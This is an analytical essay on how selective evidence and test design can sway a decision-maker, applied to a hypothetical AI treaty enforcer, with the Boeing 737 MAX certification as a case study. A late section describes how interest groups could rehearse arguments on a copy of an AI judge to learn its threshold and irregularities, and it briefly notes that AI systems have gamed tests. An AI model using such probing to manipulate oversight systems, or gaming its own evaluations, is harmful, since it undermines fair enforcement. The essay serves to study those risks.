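### One alarm and the tests behind it

For an accuser, the fact most worth hiding may be how many times it looked. Suppose a rival has a detector that gives an alarm for 80% of breaches and for 5% of innocent facilities. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 16, so a single test that gives an alarm moves the enforcer from 30% to

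0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.275, or about 87%.

Now suppose the rival ran 20 independent tests and reveals only that one gave an alarm. If there was a breach, at least one alarm was practically certain. If there was none, the probability of at least one alarm was 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The correct posterior is therefore

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.64 × 0.7), or about 40%,

which is below the action threshold. The alarm and the detector are the same as before. Only the number of tests has changed.

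| Tests the accuser ran | Chance of at least one alarm if innocent | Correct posterior after the accuser shows an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 87% |
| 2 | 10% | 81% |
| 5 | 23% | 65% |
| 10 | 40% | 52% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |

From the eleventh test on, the enforcer should leave the facility open. An accuser that can keep testing until it gets an alarm will always get one, so the enforcer should give that alarm no weight.

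The complete results would be far more useful. A breach should have set off about 16 of the 20 alarms, so if exactly one went off, the facility is almost certainly innocent. (This relies on the tests being independent. Twenty tests that share a fault could all be wrong together.)

In 1979, Robert Rosenthal described a similar danger in science, which he called the file drawer problem. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) recounts his worst case, in which journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, and the rest sit in researchers' drawers.

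The rival can prove that a test gave an alarm by handing over the data, but it can't easily prove that it ran no other tests unless it had to register each one in advance. An enforcer that doesn't know how many tests were run has to average over the possibilities. If it thinks the rival is equally likely to have run one test or 20, an alarm raises the probability of a breach to 53%, and the enforcer closes the facility. If it puts the chance of 20 tests at 60%, the same alarm raises the probability to only 49%, and it does nothing, even if the rival honestly ran a single test. Suspicion that some accusers select their results can therefore stop the enforcer from acting on good evidence from others.

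### When the best result is more useful than a random one

If the enforcer knows how many tests were run, selection can reduce its mistakes. Suppose it knows that the accuser always runs two tests and reports any alarm. By acting on reported alarms, the enforcer makes mistakes in 8.0% of cases, compared with 9.5% when the accuser runs one test. The second test catches most of the breaches that the first one misses, and this outweighs the extra false alarms. With three tests, the mistakes rise to 10.2%. With 20, the enforcer does best to ignore the alarms, which leaves it making mistakes in 30% of cases.

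*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) works out when a receiver learns more from selected readings than from the same number chosen at random. The readings are graded, like temperatures, and each is the true value plus random noise. A sender takes a number of readings and shows the receiver a fixed number of the highest. The receiver knows both numbers and corrects for the selection.

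Whether the receiver is worse off seeing only the highest of k readings depends on the shape of the noise. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, taking the highest reading shifts the noise upwards by log k and leaves its spread unchanged, so the receiver subtracts log k and is no better or worse off. If large errors are rarer than in the Gumbel case, as they are with normal (bell-shaped) noise, the highest readings bunch together and are more informative. The highest of 20 readings with normal noise varies only about half as much as a single random reading. With exponential noise, the highest of 20 is less informative because it varies about a quarter more than a random reading.

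An enforcer might be better off with a rival's hottest thermal reading out of 20 than with one reading taken at random, provided it knew there were 20 and knew the shape of the noise. It would still learn much more from all 20. Di Tillio and colleagues find that, when noise is normally distributed, the highest of a known number of readings is more useful to the receiver than a random reading, but a reading drawn only from those above a cut-off is less useful.

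They also show that selection by the accuser and selection by the accused cannot both be harmful in this setting. If someone takes two readings and tosses a coin to decide whether to show the higher or the lower, the result is the same as showing one at random. A receiver that is told whether it is seeing the higher or the lower has more information, so it can't do worse on average than it would with a random reading. At least one of the two kinds of selection must therefore be harmless.

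Real receivers often don't know how selective the evidence is. An earlier draft, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), reports that uncertainty about the number of readings tends to harm them. It also finds that selection can help even an unsuspecting receiver, if that receiver is strongly inclined to reject the sender's claim at the outset. Selected evidence makes the receiver accept more often, and the benefit of accepting more true claims can outweigh the harm of accepting more false ones. An enforcer with a very high action threshold might benefit in this way, but one that already acts on weak evidence probably wouldn't.

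### What journals published and what the regulator held

Antidepressant trials offer a rare chance to compare a selected record with a nearly complete one. To get a new drug approved in the United States, a company must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including the ones that failed, but doctors mostly see what journals publish.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) matched published articles with the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 drugs in 12,564 patients.

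| | FDA files | Journals |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 51 |
| Apparently positive | 38 (51%) | 48 (94%) |
| Apparently negative or questionable | 36 (49%) | 3 (6%) |

Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the 36 that the FDA considered negative or questionable, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a way that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed a positive outcome. The published articles made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the FDA's data did, and between 11% and 69% more effective for individual drugs.

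Those 11 articles show that selection also happens within a study. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments*, which covers these trials and 31 later ones, describes how articles made negative trials look positive by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or swapping the main outcome with a secondary one that had turned out better. The numbers in such an article can all be genuine. An enforcer that knew how many tests an accuser had run could still be misled if it didn't know how many outcomes each test had measured, or which of them the accuser had originally meant to count.

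Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies failed to submit negative trials, journals rejected them, or both, so the omissions may not have been meant to deceive doctors. Even so, their findings show that a collection of mostly genuine results can be badly unrepresentative, and that a reader can't detect this from the collection alone. Doctors could not draw conclusions from a missing trial, as the unravelling argument assumes, if they didn't know it existed, whereas the FDA knew about the trials because companies had to report them.

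The gap has since narrowed. In a follow-up on four newer drugs, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found that journals had accurately reported 7 of 15 negative trials, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Journals exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 standard deviations, half the 0.10 found for the older ones. New rules on registering trials and reporting their results took effect between the two studies and may explain some of the improvement, though 30 trials of four drugs are too few to be sure.

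### Selective sharing when scientists hide nothing

Even if scientists published every result, an interest group could choose which ones to show a decision-maker. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this tactic, based on the American tobacco industry's campaign of the 1950s. In 1954 the industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking.

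In the model, scientists compare an established treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often, for example 55% of the time. Those who think the new treatment is probably better test it a fixed number of times in each round. They share their results with some or all of their colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers start out doubting the new treatment, do no research and hear from a limited number of scientists. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and shows the policymakers only those that make the new treatment look worse.

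Weatherall and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times for each combination of settings and looked at the runs in which the scientists reached the right answer. In many settings, the policymakers became almost certain of the wrong one. Without the propagandist, the policymakers usually learned the truth a little later than the scientists.

Small studies help the propagandist most. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, about 26% of studies with ten patients will suggest that it is worse than the old one. This falls to about 13% with 100 patients and less than 0.1% with 1,000. Policymakers therefore did better when the scientists spent a fixed budget on a few large studies. They also did better when the treatment's advantage was larger and when they heard from more scientists. Adding scientists to the field did not generally help a policymaker who listened to the same number as before, because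 it gave the propagandist more misleading results to choose from.

In a second version, the propagandist runs honest studies of its own and publishes only the ones that support its position. If it can afford 1,000 observations, its best strategy is to run 1,000 studies of one patient each and report every failure. The policymakers then hear of roughly 450 failures and no successes.

In the first version, policymakers could hear the same result twice, once from a scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the pattern remained but the propagandist had less influence, particularly on policymakers who heard from many scientists.

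A bigger limitation is that the policymakers apply Bayes' rule to each result as if the propagandist had not selected it. An enforcer that understood the propagandist's strategy would discount those results heavily, just as it would discount one alarm out of 20. The model therefore shows how badly selective sharing can mislead a receiver that overlooks selection, but not how well it would work on one that looks for it. Experiments are needed to find out how current AI judges treat mixed evidence.

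### Records that pass through many hands

A new enforcer would probably inherit files from national agencies, and its prior beliefs would rest largely on them. Each file may have passed through many officials, any of whom could have removed evidence.

*Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) models people who pass evidence down a line of successors. Its examples are parents who tell their children that hard work pays and managers who tell new staff the same. A security service would fit the model if each officer wanted the next to take a threat seriously. Each officer receives one new item of genuine evidence and, with probability δ, the file that the previous officer passed on. Otherwise the file is lost. Each officer then decides which items to hand to a successor, who can't see what has been removed or when a file was last lost.

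Antić and Pei show that officers become more selective as delivery becomes more reliable. As δ approaches 1, they pass on only the most alarming kind of item and conceal everything else.

The reason is that each item in the file also tells the successor about items that are missing. Suppose officers keep alarming items and remove reassuring ones. Every additional alarming item implies another stretch of time in which reassuring items may have arrived and disappeared. Let p be the probability that a new item is of a kind officers keep if the threat is real, and q the same probability if it isn't. An item with likelihood ratio L then multiplies the successor's odds by

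L × [1 − δ(1 − q)] / [1 − δ(1 − p)].

The fraction is below 1 because p is larger than q. It shrinks as δ rises because a file that is rarely lost covers longer stretches of removed items.

Suppose strongly alarming items arrive 30% of the time if the threat is real and 10% if it isn't, so L is 3. Mildly alarming items arrive 30% and 20% of the time, so L is 1.5. The rest are reassuring. If officers usually hold back both alarming kinds and files arrive half the time, including a mild item multiplies the successor's odds that the threat is real by 1.22, compared with leaving it out. An officer who wants to alarm the successor will therefore include it. If files arrive 95% of the time, the multiplier is 0.81, so the same officer leaves the item out. The officer's choice switches when δ, the chance that a file arrives, is about 77%.

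This is the reverse of Dye's result, in which a sender that is more likely to have evidence discloses more of it. In Dye's model the sender has at most one item, so a sender that shows it can't be hiding anything else.

Reliable delivery is still valuable. Antić and Pei find that, in the most informative equilibria with a fixed cut-off, successors learn more as δ rises, even though they see fewer kinds of evidence. The main result covers only equilibria in which officers keep everything above some level of alarm, or in which replacing a weaker item with a stronger one always makes the successor more worried. In some other equilibria, officers pass on only mildly alarming items and conceal the strongest ones. The model also assumes that each officer cares only about the immediate successor, whereas a real agency might plan further ahead.

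An enforcer that inherits such a file will overestimate the threat if it treats the file as complete. Suppose files arrive 95% of the time, officers keep only strongly alarming items, and the file contains five of them. An enforcer that initially put the probability of a threat at 30% would raise it to 99% if it assumed the five items were all the evidence there had ever been. If it allowed for the removed items, it would raise it only to about 41%. To calculate the lower figure, it would need to know what the officers had kept, what they had removed and how often files had gone missing. A log of removed items would help, but officers who wanted to alarm their successors had little reason to keep one.

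## Technical assessments: influence through the choice of test

An enforcer could stop accusers from hiding failed tests by making them register each test in advance and hand over every result, but accusers would still choose which tests to register. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that this choice alone can sway a decision-maker that reasons perfectly, knows exactly how the test works and sees the true result.

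### An open test that favours the accuser

"Bayesian Persuasion" uses the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses, and he must by law report all the results. The judge starts with a 30% probability of guilt and convicts if it reaches 50%. The running example uses the same figures, so a rival that commissions a test of the computing facility can be treated as the prosecutor.

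A perfect test would get the facility closed in 30% of cases. The rival does better with a worse test, one that flags every violator and also 3/7 (about 43%) of compliant facilities. After a flag, the probability of a breach is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%,

which just reaches the threshold. The enforcer therefore acts in 60% of cases, although it knows that only 30% are breaches and knows why the rival picked this test. (At exactly 50% the enforcer has no preference, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that it then does what the sender wants. A test that flagged 42% of compliant facilities would avoid the tie and still get 59% closed.)

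False accusers who paid a $1 million fee also filed 3/7 of the time, because in both cases a higher rate would push the probability that an accusation is true below the 50% threshold. The enforcer could act on only a quarter of the reports in the fee case, but it can act on every flag here because the error rate is built into the test.

The enforcer gains nothing from the test. Without it, every facility would stay open and the enforcer would be wrong in 30% of cases, all of them missed breaches. With it, the enforcer is again wrong in 30% of cases, all of them innocent facilities that it closed. A higher threshold forces the rival to commission a better test:

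| Action threshold | Compliant facilities that the rival's best test flags | Cases in which the enforcer acts | Cases in which it closes an innocent facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 60% | 30% |
| 80% | 11% | 37.5% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 33% | 3% |

A facility's owner can use the same method. Suppose earlier evidence has put the probability of a breach at 60%, so the enforcer will close the facility unless it learns something new. The owner's best test clears every compliant facility and two-thirds of violators. Half of the cleared facilities are then in breach, and if the enforcer keeps facilities open when the odds are even, 80% stay open although only 40% comply. If the test caught fewer than a third of violators, a cleared facility would still be more likely than not to be in breach, and the enforcer would close it.

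Each side wants a test only when the decision is going against it. At 30% the decision favors the owner, and at 60% it favors the rival.

### Why a step in the enforcer's response matters

A graph can illustrate the argument, with the enforcer's probability of a breach on the horizontal axis and the rival's chance of getting a closure on the vertical axis. The line stays at zero until 50%, then jumps to one. With no test, the enforcer's probability of a breach is 30%, so the rival has no chance of getting a closure.

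A test replaces the single belief of 30% with several possible posteriors, which must average 30% under Bayes' rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that for any set of posteriors with that average, there is a test that produces them. The rival's best test produces a posterior of 0% in 40% of cases and 50% in the other 60%, which averages 30% (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3).

A straight line between those two points on the graph rises from zero at 0% to one at 50%. At 30% its height is 0.6, which is the rival's chance of success. No other line between two points on the graph is higher at 30%. The highest points that such lines reach at each prior form a lid on the graph, which rises steadily to one at 50% and then stays level. The rival can gain from choosing the test at any prior where the lid is above the graph.

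(Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed this geometry in the 1960s, as Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, recounts. They were working for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on whether American negotiating strategy might reveal something about the American arsenal to the Russians.)

The rival gains because of the step in the enforcer's response. A facility stays open whether the probability of a breach is 30% or 0%, so the rival loses nothing if a test lowers it from 30% to 0%. It can therefore choose a test that clears the facility in some cases and raises the probability enough to close it in others. If the enforcer's response rose in proportion to the probability of a breach, for example through more hours of inspection, the graph would be a straight line and the average response would be the same whatever test the rival chose. An enforcer might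 therefore do well to use graded responses where it can, although some responses, such as bombing a data centre, can't be graded.

Even a proportional response protects the enforcer only if both sides start from the same prior. A rival that privately thinks a breach is 60% likely expects an accurate test to raise the enforcer's estimate from 30%, so it will willingly pay for one. Alonso and Câmara (2016) study such disagreements in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. According to Kamenica, they show that in richer settings a sender can usually gain from designing the test even when the receiver is already mistaken in the sender's favour.

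Kamenica and Gentzkow also analyse a case in which a politician chooses a policy on a scale and a lobby wants a weighted average of the best policy and its own fixed target. If the best policy has more than half the weight, the lobby does best to fund a study that reveals everything. If it has less than half, the lobby does best to fund no study. The lobby never gains by funding a slanted study instead. Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that this is hard to reconcile with the fact that industry-funded studies often favour the industry. They suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that sponsors may be able to distort results afterwards, or that the real payoffs may differ from those in the example.

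### What the sender must commit to, and what it must know

In this model the sender commits to a test before anyone knows the result. This assumption is strong, but less so than it looks, because Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same if the sender sees the result privately and may withhold it, as long as the sender can't falsify the result and the receiver knows which test the sender ran. The receiver then treats silence as bad news, as in the unravelling argument. Kamenica and Gentzkow give registered clinical trials as a real example of commitment. Registration would therefore protect an enforcer from hidden tests, but it would also give the sender the commitment that Bayesian persuasion needs.

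Frechette (2017) varies the degree of commitment in a laboratory game. A sender publicly chooses a plan for reporting the colour of a ball, then learns the colour and may secretly revise the plan. The message the receiver sees follows the original plan with probability ρ. When ρ is 1, the game is Bayesian persuasion. When ρ is 0, it is cheap talk if the messages are unverifiable and disclosure if they are verifiable.

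Imperfect commitment by the rival may not help the enforcer at all. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rival can tamper with the result and report a flag whatever the test found. The rival then commissions a stricter test that flags 2/7 of compliant facilities. Tampering brings the total back up to 3/7, and the enforcer still acts in 60% of cases. The scheme fails completely once the chance of tampering passes 3/7, because no test can then make a flag credible enough. This fits a more general result that Kamenica reports: the sender's payoff usually drops suddenly at some level of credibility, but under a fairly mild condition that level is below full credibility.

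The assumption about what the sender knows is harder to defend. In the model, the sender designs the test without knowing the truth, or at least without letting what it knows affect the design. This may describe a rival state that only suspects a breach, but an owner normally knows whether it is breaking the rules. An owner that knew it was compliant would want the most accurate test available, so an enforcer should be suspicious of an owner that chooses a test that clears two-thirds of violators.

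The sender also has to know the enforcer's prior and threshold. Published rules would reveal the threshold, and a group that could simulate the enforcer might measure both. If a rival thought the threshold was equally likely to be 50% or 80%, it would do best to design the test for 80%, which would succeed in 37.5% of cases. A test designed for 50% would succeed in 60% of cases if the threshold were 50% but in none if it were 80%, an average of 30%. Uncertainty about the threshold would therefore cut the share of compliant facilities that the test flags from 43% to 11%. But states might not accept an enforcer that kept its standard of proof secret.

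Complexity offers less protection. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, Dughmi and Xu (2016) prove that when a receiver has many possible actions, calculating the sender's exact payoff from the best scheme can be intractable. But they also give a fast sampling method that comes close to the best result if the receiver will accept advice very slightly worse than its best option.

If the enforcer can run its own check after seeing the result, the rival has to offer a more accurate test. Suppose the enforcer loses a tenth as much by running a conclusive check as by making a wrong decision. It would check any flag that left more than a 10% chance of innocence, so the rival's best test is one whose flags are right 90% of the time. The enforcer acts in 33% of cases and never needs to run a check. Kamenica describes a general version of this result, by Matyskova, in which the receiver's ability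 to check never helps the sender (here, the rival) but can help or hurt the receiver (the enforcer).

### How much room a tester has

A real assessor has to choose among methods that experts would accept, so it can't invent a test with any error rates it likes. That choice can still leave it a lot of room to influence the enforcer.

Suppose a treaty restricted any AI model able to complete more than half of a fixed set of tasks. In 100 attempts, one model completes 40 tasks properly, fails 40 and cheats on the other 20, for example by finding the answers instead of working them out. Its score is 40% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts, and 60% if the tester counts them as successes.

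The developer could argue that cheating counts as failing the task, which would keep the model within the limit. A rival could reply that a model able to cheat is at least as dangerous as one that completes the task. Both arguments are reasonable, and an enforcer would have to choose between them before it had a result to compare with the limit.

The tester also chooses the software that connects the model to the tasks. Using the same basic software for every model makes their scores comparable. Software tailored to one model may raise its score and better show what it can do with good support, which could matter more than comparability to an enforcer concerned with danger.

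Honest testers could disagree about either choice. A tester with a stake in the result could pick the method that suited its interests, publish a single figure and describe the method truthfully.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the enforcer knows how often the test is wrong, so it can discount such a result correctly. Nobody has comparable error rates for a test of whether a new AI system is dangerous, and an enforcer that had to guess them could end up worse off than with no test.

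### Accepting the firm's own assessment

Regulators sometimes rely on a firm's assessment because their own would cost more. Agrell and Gautier (2010), in *A theory of soft capture*, model a government that pays a regulator to find out whether a firm's costs are low or high. The regulator can pay to produce a good estimate or get a less accurate one from the firm for free. The government can't judge an estimate's quality, so it pays the same for either. The regulator passes on the firm's estimate and saves the expense, and the firm keeps more profit because the government knows less about its costs. Neither has to bribe the other or promise anything.

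One example is the American workplace safety agency's 1974 regulation of exposure to vinyl chloride. The agency relied on an estimate by industry consultants that compliance would cost $1 billion, but the actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. In another example, the Swedish government asked its energy regulator for rules on the quality of electricity supply. In 2001 the regulator endorsed a voluntary scheme by the industry association. When parliament pressed it for independent rules, its final proposal still drew on the structure and payments in that scheme.

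The government in the model can instead pay the regulator according to results, but this is expensive, partly because it gives a low-cost firm a reason to offer bribes. If the firm's estimate is nearly as good as the regulator's, the government does better to tolerate soft capture and allow for the lower accuracy. The government still needs a capable regulator, because the firm supplies an estimate only to head off a more accurate one. The better the regulator's own estimate would be, the better the firm's has to be.

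Much of this would not apply to an AI enforcer with no private interest in saving effort. It would not pocket the savings, so nobody would need to pay it by results. Agrell and Gautier also suggest that human regulators accept a firm's figures for fear that the firm will appeal and damage their careers, which would not worry a machine. (Whether a real system would be so diligent is uncertain, because AI systems have sometimes gamed the tests they were given.)

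The problem returns when the enforcer's budget is limited. Suppose the enforcer oversees 100 facilities, each with a 30% probability of a breach, and can afford to test ten of them with 90% accuracy. If it leaves the other 90 open, it will make 28 mistakes on average, one among the facilities it tested and 27 among the rest. If the operators of those 90 supply tests that are 80% accurate, the total falls to 19, so a faithful enforcer should accept the operators' tests.

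However, the operators choose how accurate their tests are. When a test is equally accurate for violators and compliant facilities, a flag raises the probability of a breach from 30% to at least 50% only if the test is right at least 70% of the time. An operator that supplied a test with 69% accuracy would be cooperating, but its facility would stay open whatever the result. If all 90 operators did this, the enforcer would again make 28 mistakes.

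The enforcer could respond by using its own ten tests on the operators with the weakest assessments. This would work well if only a few operators submitted weak assessments. If every operator submitted an equally weak one, each would face only a one in ten chance of a proper test, which might not be enough to make any of them improve.

### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators identified flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) as a contributing cause. MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In its review, the FAA (2022) listed safety issues with the system, including its reliance on a single sensor, its ability to repeat its commands and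 how far it could move the stabiliser.

Boeing did much of the FAA's assessment work itself. American law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS but handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

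Boeing changed MCAS during this process. It originally designed the system for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and limited it to moving the stabiliser 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020) found that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not.

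A follow-up audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that Boeing had not identified MCAS as significant, so the agency did not focus on it. The assessment Boeing submitted also left out its assumptions about how pilots would react to a malfunction.

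Those assumptions mattered because a fault that may be minor if the pilot corrects it within seconds can destroy the aircraft if the pilot is slow. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a simulator test in which one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic. An assessor who assumed quick reactions could find the system acceptable without falsifying a measurement.

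Official investigators differed in how harshly they assigned blame. In the House report, the committee's Democratic staff attribute the crashes partly to "regulatory capture". They also accuse Boeing of withholding crucial information from the FAA, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, which adds that Republicans on the committee called the report partisan. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the process did not ensure that Boeing's deputised staff were independent enough. Both accounts can be right, because a regulator that relies on the manufacturer's assessments can follow its process and still be badly informed.

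The case resembles soft capture because a small office accepted assessments it could not easily have produced itself. Bayesian persuasion fits less well, because the FAA engineers could not allow for assumptions behind the test that they did not know about. Some of what happened was plain concealment. The aircraft had an alert to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, and Boeing discovered that the alert did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. DeFazio and Larsen, the two Democrats who led the House investigation, say in a letter to the inspector general that Boeing hid this from the FAA for more than a year.

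A single AI enforcer that held all the agency's records might have avoided one of the failures by comparing what the flight-test staff knew with the older description of MCAS in the certification file. It still could not have read the documents that Boeing never sent.

When Boeing applied to return the aircraft to service, the FAA itself decided whether the design changes met its rules instead of delegating those decisions, HSToday reports. But the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The agency was now running the tests itself, but unlike the researchers who independently road-tested Volkswagen's diesel cars, it had not kept the manufacturer out of them.

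## How an AI judge can be studied in advance, and how present ones weigh evidence

A sender that wants to sway an enforcer has to predict how it will respond to a given piece of evidence. With a human official, the sender must guess from past decisions or hire someone who used to work in the office, and an official who gets the same question twice will notice. An AI enforcer can be studied more directly. Anyone with a copy of it, or a close enough imitation, can submit a draft file, read the verdict, change one page and try again, and the enforcer in use will have no record of these trials.

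An AI enforcer is appealing partly because it can apply one rule to every case for decades and auditors can examine it by running it. The same properties make its rule easier for an interest group to learn. The group could train a model on the enforcer's published decisions, or experiment on the commercial model that engineers built it from. A party to the treaty might already have a copy of the enforcer, because the parties would want to inspect it for backdoors.

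### Rehearsing on a copy

*Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (Harris, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) adds this kind of rehearsal to Bayesian persuasion, a model in which a sender chooses an openly reported test. The sender is unsure what the receiver believes and how readily it acts, but knows how likely each possibility is. Before committing to a test, the sender can query a simulation of the receiver a limited number of times. Each query describes a test and a result, and the simulation shows whether the receiver would act on that result.

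In the running example, where the prior is 30%, suppose the rival thinks the action threshold is equally likely to be 40% or 80%. If the rival knew the threshold was 40%, its best test would get the enforcer to act in 75% of cases (0.3/0.4). If it knew the threshold was 80%, the figure would be 37.5%, as before. A rival that always knew the threshold would therefore succeed in 56.25% of cases on average.

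A rival that doesn't know the threshold has to choose one test for both possibilities:

| What the rival does | Action if the threshold is 40% | Action if the threshold is 80% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the threshold, then designs the test | 75% | 37.5% | 56.25% |
| Guesses 40% | 75% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Guesses 80% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

No other test beats 37.5% here. But the rival can close the gap just by asking a copy of the enforcer whether it would act on a flag that left the probability of a breach at 60%. A yes means the threshold is 40%, and a no means it is 80%.

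Adding more possible thresholds would not protect the enforcer for long. Harris and colleagues show that when the receiver can only act or not act, each question splits the possibilities at a cut-off, so the sender can roughly halve them each time. Ten questions can pick out one threshold from 1,024. The sender has to plan ahead, because the question that would help most on its own may be a poor start to a series, but Harris and colleagues provide a fast algorithm that finds a nearly optimal series. With three or more possible responses, one question can split the possibilities into more than two groups, and their method is no longer fast. Graded responses, which weaken the incentive to design slanted tests, might also make rehearsal harder to plan, though each answer could reveal more.

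The copy need not be exact. Harris and colleagues find that the sender's success declines gradually as the simulation gets worse. Suppose the rival's imitation gives the right answer 90% of the time. After a "yes", the rival uses the test for a 40% threshold and succeeds in 0.9 × 75%, or 67.5%, of cases. After a "no", it uses the test for an 80% threshold and succeeds in 37.5%. The average is 52.5%, which preserves four-fifths of the gain from a perfect copy. Finding out about the rehearsal wouldn't help the enforcer. In this model it already sees the design of the test, and it would learn nothing more about the facility from the questions that led to that design.

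A sender can also learn by trial and error instead of reasoning about thresholds. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, built persuasion games out of online debates. One language model, the sender, argued for a claim, and another, the receiver, chose its stance on that claim. The receiver was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Stronger senders generally moved it further. Cheng and You then trained small senders by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for shifting the receiver's stance. A sender with three billion parameters became about as persuasive as much larger models, and its improvement carried over to receivers it had not trained against.

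This last result matters most here because it suggests that a group without a copy of the enforcer could practise on a different model. But the games concerned disputed opinions, not facts that evidence could settle, and nobody knows whether a stronger receiver would be as easy to learn. To check that their receiver was a plausible stand-in for a reasonable listener, Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 conversations. They concluded that it changed its mind in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. That leaves open whether it allowed for the sender's motives, as the receiver in the economic models does.

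### Whether the standard of proof should be secret

In the example, keeping the enforcer's threshold secret reduces the rival's success rate from 56.25% to 37.5%, but doesn't necessarily reduce the enforcer's mistakes. When the rival knows the threshold, the enforcer makes a mistake in 26.25% of cases. When the threshold is secret, the rival does equally well designing the test for a threshold of 80% or 40%. If it designs the test for 80%, the enforcer closes an innocent facility in 7.5% of cases and misses no breaches. If it designs the test for 40%, the enforcer makes a mistake in 37.5% of cases on average. It closes an innocent facility in 22.5% and misses a breach in another 15%, because half the time its threshold is too high for it to act on any flag.

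Which of these happens depends on small changes in the numbers. The rival would prefer the more accurate test if the lower threshold were 45%, but at 35% it would prefer the less accurate one and accept that it would fail half the time.

An enforcer could get the same benefit as secrecy by announcing a threshold of 80%, which would force the rival to use the more accurate test. But in other cases, the enforcer would have to let the facility stay open even when honest evidence puts the probability of a breach at 60% or 70%. If a missed breach is much worse than a wrongful closure, that drawback could outweigh the benefit.

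Parties to a treaty also have a strong claim to know the standard the enforcer will judge them by. A state that loses a case can't argue that the evidence fell short of a standard it has never seen, and other states can't check that the enforcer holds everyone to the same one. Secrecy would also give an advantage to the groups that built the enforcer, inspected it or could afford to imitate it. In the example, they would succeed in 56.25% of cases and everyone else in 37.5%. Publishing the threshold would at least remove that advantage.

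The parties could, however, publish the standard of proof without publishing the software. They could let one another's inspectors run the enforcer in a supervised facility for a limited number of trials. The limit would do little to hide a threshold, because inspectors could find it with a few questions and the enforcer's decisions would gradually reveal it anyway. It might do more to hide irregularities, such as a tendency to favour whichever argument comes first. Unlike an ideal Bayesian receiver, present AI systems have several irregularities that a rival could find.

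### One-sided verdicts on mixed evidence

The closest thing to an AI enforcer that researchers can test today is an LLM judge, a large language model that reaches verdicts on evidence or arguments. An enforcer will often receive conflicting evidence, and it should be able to report the conflict instead of picking a side. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether LLM judges do this.

The judges checked factual claims against a file of evidence and could return one of four verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is insufficient. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking benchmark, and annotators had labelled 150 of them as having conflicting evidence. Each judge saw all the evidence the annotators had collected, including both sides where it conflicted. The instructions explained when to answer "conflicting", forbade reducing such a case to one side,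 and gave three worked examples.

| Judge | One-sided verdicts on the 150 conflicting claims |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% |

When Xu replaced the instructions with a neutral list of the four verdicts, the rates rose to between 59% and 64%. An enforcer's designers could therefore reduce the problem considerably by choosing better instructions, but even very explicit instructions left much of it.

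The judges seem to avoid leaving a case undecided, whatever the reason. On 35 claims where the annotators thought the evidence was insufficient, the judges still picked a side between 9% and 29% of the time. Requesting more evidence can help a judge that has too little, but not one that already has both sides and ignores one of them.
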